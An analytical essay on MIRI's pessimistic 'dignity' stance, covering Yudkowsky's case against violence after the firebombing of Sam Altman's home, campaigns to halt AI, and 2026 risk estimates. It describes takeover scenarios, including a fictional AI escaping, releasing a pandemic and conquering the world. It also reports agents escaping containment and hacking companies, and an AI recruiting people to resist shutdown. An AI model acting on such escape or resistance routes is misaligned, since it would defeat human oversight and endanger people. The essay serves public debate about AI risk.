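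Yudkowsky defended the distinction between lawful force and street violence in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He grants that all law rests on force, but argues that in a well-run state the force comes from a few known sources, and people can avoid it by learning and obeying the rules, as they do when they pay their taxes. Most people feel less threatened by someone who calls for a law than by someone who calls for street violence, and he thinks they are right.

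He also complains that opponents have invented quotations in which he calls for bombing or "nuking" datacenters. *TIME* gave him one day to write the article, but he thought his wording made clear that he meant states defending an established ban, not "some guy with a truck bomb". He considers nuclear weapons unnecessary for this and calls the taboo against using them first one of the great triumphs since the Second World War.

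He stated the threat openly because countries can stumble into war by misreading each other. On one view of 1939, Hitler took Britain's polite diplomatic language as a sign that it wouldn't defend Poland. A commenter answered that Hitler had relied on a foreign minister who was convinced the British were bluffing. If so, plain language may not be enough, because a government can understand a threat and still not believe it.

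Other readers questioned whether state force is so predictable. One who lives in Russia said the essay's distinction had felt unintuitive because Russian laws are written so that everyone breaks them, which lets the authorities punish anyone they choose. Another pointed out that in the English Civil War, Parliament justified using force against the king by citing rules he had broken.

Yudkowsky limited his claim to well-run states, so these examples don't refute it, but they show that predictability comes from good rules and institutions rather than from a government's involvement. His argument therefore supports a public treaty with inspections, warnings and a chance to comply. It would not justify a surprise attack merely because a state carried it out.

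### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Yudkowsky wrote the essay after someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 10 April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas, who pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. He faced federal and local charges, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), ABC7 San Francisco's report on a court hearing on 8 July.

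Prosecutors say he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and told security guards he wanted to kill everyone inside. They allege he had written about opposing AI companies and was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. His lawyer said he had acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The lawyer also accused the district attorney of oversimplifying the case. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

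Police also considered whether he had help. In *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, Maxwell (2026) reported that they were looking for a young woman who had called his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call alone is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

The two accounts of his motive are compatible, since a person can oppose AI companies and also be psychotic. But these allegations do not establish that he expected human extinction, since people oppose AI companies for many other reasons. The attack would support the charge against pessimism only if he had reasoned from poor odds to a desperate gamble, and the allegations don't show that either. The attack does show that hostility to AI companies can accompany serious violence, so people who warn about AI have good reason to state clearly that they oppose violence.

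Yudkowsky accepts that the movement's leaders have a duty to ask their followers to behave peacefully, and says they do ask this. He denies that they should stop discussing extinction in case a disturbed person reacts badly, because no movement can prevent every such act and the danger is too important not to discuss. He also objects to the argument that a fear of extinction must be false because somebody could use it to justify violence, since whether AI is dangerous doesn't depend on how people would react to the answer.

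### Whether lone violence could work

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky's main argument against private violence is that it can't prevent extinction. A superintelligent AI could kill people on the other side of the world, so closing the datacenters in one city or country would protect nobody. The people and companies involved are also replaceable. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Yudkowsky expects that Google would dismiss him and appoint someone else. If Google gave up AI, its researchers would move to other companies, which would buy the same chips.

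He contrasts this with climate change, where preventing one coal-fired power plant leaves the world slightly cooler. Stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death, not save 5% of humanity. People who feared nuclear war after 1945 faced a similar problem, and they built international agreements that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove how worried they were.

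Yudkowsky compares violence to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer. However certain the parent is that the child will die, "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer". A commenter thought this would not persuade anyone tempted by violence, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while Altman plainly has some influence on AI. The commenter suggested comparing the attacker to someone who kills cigarette smokers to stop a daughter's cancer from returning. Smokers have some connection with the disease, but the plan is still monstrous and useless.

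Another reader objected that slowing AI even a little could be valuable. If Google's laboratory closed while it was in the lead, the delay might give governments several more months to pass laws. This reader was defending local political campaigns, not violence, but the objection also complicates Yudkowsky's case against violence. His measure of dignity gives credit for tiny improvements in humanity's odds, so he can't reject violence only because it would fail to save the world. He also has to show that it makes survival less likely.

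Yudkowsky argues that an effective halt needs support from voters and governments, and that violence drives them away. A commenter answered the objection about delay similarly, by distinguishing local efforts that help to build a coalition from those that make one harder to build. Yudkowsky also points to social media posts in which supporters of faster AI development taunt their opponents for not being violent. He argues that people who expected violence to slow AI would be afraid to encourage it, so the taunts suggest that these supporters expect violence to help their own side. One commenter pointed out that a post he had quoted was a joke meant to make the same point as his essay.

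Yudkowsky also cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements achieve their aims more often than violent ones, especially in countries with working police. Several readers doubted the statistics. One suggested that violent movements that win may intimidate people into describing them favorably, and that few researchers want to publish evidence that violence works. The same reader noted that members of the Weathermen, an American group that carried out bombings, later got good university jobs. Someone replied that the careers of former members don't show that the group achieved its political aims.

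A reader who had reviewed research on protests was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40% confident that violence backfires. The reader thought the studies were too coarse to show how a few violent acts affect a mostly peaceful movement, but guessed that a wholly peaceful movement would do best. The evidence therefore supports Yudkowsky's advice but leaves the size of the backlash uncertain. For AI, this evidence adds to an already strong argument against violence, because a halt requires rival governments to cooperate and attacking one executive does nothing to bring that about.

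Some people were uneasy that Yudkowsky relied so much on the claim that violence wouldn't work, and asked whether terrorism would be acceptable if it did. He denied having said that it would be and again pointed to *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. Others who work on AI safety said that trying to murder Altman was evil for the same reasons that murder usually is, although they doubted that this would persuade someone already considering it.

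One reader explained that many people want to hear the moral statement first because someone who argues at length about effectiveness sounds as if they might reach a different conclusion tomorrow. The reader suggested that ordinary morality may matter even more at the end of the world, when people most need to trust each other, but was not sure how far this could be proved. Both arguments are needed, the practical one to reach people who think the emergency has suspended morality, and the moral one to assure everybody else that they are safe even if the practical calculation changes.

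Another reader asked what people should do if AI companies use their wealth to prevent legal intervention. Someone answered that, from Yudkowsky's perspective, humanity would go extinct, "Hopefully, dying with some dignity". They added that anyone who tried to stop AI by force would have to defeat the American and Chinese militaries and those of any other country that protected its own AI industry. That would be much harder than winning the political argument.

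## What the stance says to work on

To raise humanity's log-odds of survival, people at MIRI in 2022 mostly recommended thinking clearly, talking candidly about the danger, finding new ideas for alignment, and building teams that could exploit a lucky surprise. MIRI's staff spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, continuing older research programs on a smaller scale, debating with other researchers, and writing up their views. They also helped set up a shared office for other AI safety groups.

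An optimist could have recommended nearly all of this, so pessimism seemed to have changed MIRI's mood more than its plans. *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, a LessWrong post, similarly complained that MIRI might be right to stick with alignment because its staff were best at it, but could have told everyone else that alignment wasn't working and that they should try something different.

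### Slowing AI down

The obvious alternative was to stop people from building dangerous AI. In April 2022, a LessWrong member called lc posted *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*, which compared this approach to Israel's response to Iran's nuclear program. Israel tries to prevent an Iranian bomb rather than waiting for someone to invent a harmless one. For AI, lc proposed a peaceful version, in which organized groups would persuade leading researchers to stop.

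Readers objected that the most worried researchers would leave first and the least careful would finish the job. lc replied that a worried researcher who speeds up AGI isn't much of a safeguard. Another reader had argued for years against calling for a ban. This reader pointed out that governments struggle to limit fossil fuels even though nearly all climate scientists agree about the danger, and thought AI was in a worse position because its only acknowledged experts were the equivalent of oil engineers and executives. The reader had wanted to win over the industry before confronting it, but changed course partly because AGI now seemed likely around 2030 instead of 2040.

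Yudkowsky doubted that delay would help, since weaker companies would soon catch up with any that held back. In *AGI ruin* he made an exception only for a severe worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. MIRI later campaigned for something very close to this, but in 2022 he didn't treat it as a realistic aim.

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, thought people were judging alignment and coordination by different standards. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she parodied colleagues who had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet considered it delusional to ask many people to coordinate. She wrote that if Yudkowsky had been as easily discouraged about alignment in 2005 as people were about coordination, there would be no AI safety community.

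She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification, though they never explicitly agreed to hold back. These cases show that commercial value doesn't make a technology inevitable. They are weaker evidence about AI, because countries wouldn't expect cloning to help them dominate their neighbors, as they might with AI.

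Grace also thought people undervalued short delays. Even one extra year would give eight billion people more time to improve the situation, and public opinion or relations between governments might change in that time. If each year brought a 5% chance of some event that made governments willing to halt AI, two more years would bring almost a 10% chance. A delay would also allow more time for the surprises Yudkowsky hoped for.

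### A race that nobody should want to win

The usual objection to slowing AI development is that a less careful rival will build advanced AI first. Grace examined this objection with simple two-player games. In the arms race game, each player can spend one unit to build weapons, and a player with more weapons takes all ten units of the other's property. A player who builds alone gains nine units, and the other loses ten. If both build, each loses one. Each player therefore does better by building, whatever the other does.

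She then supposed that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose all their property. Building alone is now worth −1 on average. If both build, each gets −6, while a player who abstains when the other builds still gets −10. Each should now do whatever the other does, so they could agree to abstain and neither would gain by cheating.

To extend her example, let *d* be the chance of doom if anyone builds. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*d*, which is better than abstaining only if *d* is below 45%. Against a rival who builds, building is worth −1 − 10*d*, which is better than −10 only if *d* is below 90%.

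| Chance of doom if anyone builds | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 45% to 90% | Do what the rival does |
| Above 90% | Abstain, whatever the rival does |

Grace made up the payoffs, and real thresholds would be different. Still, the game shows how a grim forecast could make cooperation easier if rivals shared it. Two governments that both put the chance of doom at 99% would hardly need a treaty, since neither would want to build. But few people are that pessimistic. Grace cited surveys in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%, and a player with that estimate would always build. The most useful work for a pessimist in this game is therefore to convince the other players that the risk is high.

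Grace was undecided about whether any particular attempt to slow AI was a good idea. She mainly wanted people to stop dismissing the whole category before thinking about it.

### MIRI turns to governments

In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It now aimed mainly for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep reckless people from getting them.

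MIRI's leaders gave two reasons. The first was that they had even less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. In a fall 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. The second was that the public and policymakers had responded to talk of extinction better than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a forum by asking everyone present for their p(doom).

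The announcement called policy work "very unlikely to save us", but MIRI's leaders thought every other plan they knew of was even less likely to work. They wanted governments that weren't ready for a halt to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to stop a dangerous project or impose a halt later. Yudkowsky and Soares thought people should use the time gained from a halt to find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

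Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI's main strength was research, and that regulators and companies needed stronger technical evidence more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She expected influencing AI companies to achieve more over the next one to three years than substantial regulation would.

A commenter worried that MIRI was giving up on alignment too early. By the commenter's count, only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to the problem, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Shared assumptions had also misled physicists, who spent decades searching for the ether until Einstein dropped their mistaken idea of space and time. The commenter feared that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" would discourage newcomers from trying anything original.

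The dignity stance gives this objection some support, because so little original work has been done that there is plenty of room for surprises. But a new theory must come early enough for people to test it and put it into practice. If AGI was nine years away, a halt would make that more likely, so the commenter and MIRI could both have wanted a halt.

### The book and the campaign

The best-known product of the new strategy is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. Kraus (2025) summarizes its argument in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Companies grow AI systems through training rather than designing their inner workings, so nobody can read a system's goals in the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Training a system to succeed makes it act as if it wants things, and those wants may differ from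 what its makers intended, just as people evolved to seek food that helped them survive and now crave ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for humans and could easily defeat them.

A proposed treaty would have states monitor most high-performance AI chips and end any research that could lead to superintelligence. MIRI has argued on its blog that even a single project under tight international control, with all others banned, would most likely kill everyone. That argument rules out the compromise of letting a careful group build superintelligence on everyone's behalf.

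In a review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains MIRI's bluntness as a bet that people are tired of cautious messages designed for focus groups and might oppose AI if someone presented the danger plainly. Yudkowsky went further in an article by The Decoder, a technology news site, saying that progress in interpretability doesn't change the outcome. In 2022 he had counted Olah's interpretability research as a gain in dignity. Both statements can be true if the research improves humanity's odds without making survival likely, but a young researcher who heard only the later one might see no reason to take up the work.

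The campaign continued in 2026. Congressman Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January, and Aaronson (2026) invited Soares to speak and take questions at the University of Texas at Austin in February. In September, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting", in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*.

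However, public attention was not constant. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a podcast with Soares, starts from the observation that people had moved on to using AI for work, school and planning their children's birthdays. MIRI's 2024 strategy relied on a change in public debate, and such a change can fade before governments act on it.

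### Whether MIRI abandoned dignity

The campaign can look like a rejection of the 2022 stance. In the dignity post, Yudkowsky called survival unattainable and expected nobody to listen in the end. But in *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe. A political movement also needs recruits who think they might win, and few voters would turn out if they were told that extinction was coming anyway.

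Yet Yudkowsky's forecast had hardly improved. Kraus reports that he told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Campaigning despite such odds is what the dignity post recommended. MIRI's reason for choosing policy also fit the stance, because its leaders picked the least hopeless plan without pretending that it was promising. A MIRI employee later told potential donors that the institute wanted to stay free to try many odd projects, each with a small chance of working.

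The change of direction also fits Yudkowsky's advice to be ready for errors in his own model. One such error was that he expected the public to react worse than it did. This surprise was much too small to save the world by itself, but MIRI noticed it and changed its plans. By then, its staff had spent two years explaining their views in public.

A halt would require governments to agree to it, rivals to comply, and people to use the extra time well, so it might still seem to depend on comfortable improbabilities. Suppose these have chances of 10%, 50% and 50%, each given that the previous ones happen. All three would then happen in 2.5% of futures, and adding this to a 0.5% chance of survival gives about 3%, a gain of 2.6 bits.

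Under Ladish's test, pursuing an unlikely halt is acceptable if humanity needs one to survive, as Yudkowsky and Soares think it does. They would be relying on a comfortable improbability only if they planned as though the treaty were already coming.

The campaign is therefore better seen as an example of the stance than as a departure from it. But the stance contributed little to the choice. Someone who values tiny gains should have compared an unlikely treaty with unlikely alignment research in 2022, when both looked nearly hopeless. lc and Grace were already urging people to make that comparison. MIRI's leaders admit that until recently they had much more hope for a technical solution, because the difficulties of a treaty were so obvious. They changed their priorities only after the public's reaction changed their forecast. Under the stance they were supposed to stay honest and keep working,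 but they chose what to work on based on their beliefs about governments.

### Critics of near-certain doom

Those beliefs depend in turn on the claim that building superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal. Kraus thinks the book fails to establish this, because nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds one.

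Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about alignment relies heavily on a comparison with evolution. Kraus answers that no engineer oversaw evolution or paused it to run tests and make corrections. Engineers might also get help from AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell its good proposals from its bad ones. Kraus grants that this might be true, but finds it hard to rule out a system that is clever enough to contribute useful ideas and reliable enough not to kill anyone.

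Even an AI that wanted to take over might fail. In the book's story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and finally conquers the world. Kraus notes that each step succeeds because somebody was careless. Better security at companies and biology laboratories would hinder such an AI, and cheaper AI systems could watch it for signs of plotting. Kraus also doubts that Sable's makers would do no real safety testing, or that nobody would suspect an AI of causing the pandemic.

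Events in 2026 partly support each side of this argument. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents began escaping containment inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July, but OpenAI did not begin to explain itself until the end of July. The company's failure to contain the agents makes the carelessness in the book easier to believe. But investigators traced the attacks to AI and the public found out, neither of which happens in Sable's world.

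Other critics point to Yudkowsky's record. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", and fairly adds that someone can be overconfident and still be right. A failed prediction is a good reason to doubt a figure like 99.5%, but a much lower figure would still be alarming.

Some critics also find it suspicious that Yudkowsky's conclusions stayed the same while the technology changed. In the 2000s he expected people to write the code for an advanced AI by hand, and he was skeptical of the neural networks that now dominate the field. A MIRI employee replied that the argument never depended on the type of system, and that neural networks make matters worse because nobody understands them.

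That reply is consistent, but it leaves critics wondering what evidence would change Yudkowsky's mind. The Decoder quotes him comparing the question to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed their view of rocks falling off cliffs. Physicists can base that view on many observations, though, which nobody yet has for superintelligence.

This disagreement affects which work looks best. Suppose that without a halt, the risk is nearly 100% if Yudkowsky is right and 30% if he isn't. A campaign for a halt has a 5% chance of success. A package of smaller measures, such as better security and monitoring, would cut the risk by ten percentage points if alignment is moderately hard but do nothing if Yudkowsky is right. Someone who gives Yudkowsky a one in four chance of being right should expect the smaller measures to cut the overall risk by 7.5 points and the campaign to cut it by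 about 2.4. Someone 95% sure that Yudkowsky is right should expect the smaller measures to cut it by only half a point and the campaign by about 4.8.

People can often do both, unless support for one undermines the other. Kraus thinks measures short of a total ban could be valuable, especially if alignment is fairly easy, and voters who hear that only a ban matters may not bother to support them. MIRI's proposed off switch shows that it accepts some intermediate steps, but its message about a single international project discourages them.

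Certainty is also risky for MIRI itself. One reader of the 2024 announcement feared that apparent progress on alignment would cost MIRI so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. The reader thought this could happen even if the progress wasn't real, since most people couldn't tell the difference. Someone replying on MIRI's behalf said that MIRI avoided resting its whole case on the difficulty of alignment, but wanted to state that view because it was true and important to the argument. They added that if MIRI turned out to be wrong about alignment, people should trust it less on other subjects too, and admitted that they would be much less enthusiastic about government intervention if they didn't think alignment was difficult.

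### The premises in late 2026

By November 2026, some researchers who had never shared Yudkowsky's near-certainty were giving very high estimates of the risk. Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him explaining that AI systems would then "call the shots", and that nobody who wanted to stop them could. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. Wells's headline makes the stronger claim that AI will probably kill most of us.

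Christiano puts the odds of an AI takeover within three years near 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reports that he gave about 10% for the next year alone. A takeover might leave many people alive, so his estimate of humanity's chance of survival would be higher than these numbers suggest. Even at a 50% chance of survival, one more bit, which doubles the odds, would add about 17 percentage points, so someone who accepts this forecast has plenty of reason to work without counting dignity.

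Christiano still disagrees with Yudkowsky about what would happen if a company built a superintelligence. In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview (Patel, 2026), Christiano gives a one in three chance, without a slowdown, of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. If a takeover requires such a system, and if this estimate and his estimate of the chance of a takeover cover the same year, they imply that the system would take over within that year about 30% of the time. Some takeovers might come later, but this is far from the near-certainty in the book's title. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hopes that AI systems will help find a solution.

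He nevertheless wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their own systems going wrong. People who disagree greatly about the odds can therefore agree on slowing down, though not on how long or how completely.

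Waiting until the danger is clearer might make a halt harder. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that an AI resisting human control could recruit people to its side and exploit their conflicts. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, the companies or the government. An off switch would be least reliable in the emergency governments built it for, which is an argument for acting before then.

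Other estimates are lower but still worrying. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, who sees perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI will end normal life within a year, by killing or enslaving people or through wars and other damage. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

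Short deadlines also affect what is worth trying. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) argues that if companies don't solve alignment in time, avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months, which is very little time to negotiate a treaty. Jurkovic recommends that people press AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments, lobby California's state government, and turn to Washington if a much worse incident makes federal action possible. Technical researchers could measure AI progress and document risks to make a pause easier to carry out. A few should keep working on alignment in case superintelligence arrives anyway. On this schedule, Thiergart's earlier preference for influencing companies looks stronger, and MIRI's international halt looks harder to achieve.

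Governments have begun to respond, contrary to Yudkowsky's expectations in 2022. At the United Nations in September 2026, world leaders called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026) welcomed this in *Statement* on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, but said practical solutions were urgently needed. In the same week, Miotti (2026) urged states in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* to ban superintelligence without waiting for another warning.

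American politics has also shifted. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a campaign group with more than $100 million from investors and AI executives received no new donations in the quarter before the midterm elections, while groups favoring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. In October the US government's new Super Intelligence Force ordered a report on the risks of AI, including loss of control, and told an official to set up a way for people to report incidents. Reports and incident records could help governments build the off switch that MIRI wanted as a fallback, but they don't stop any company from training a more capable system.
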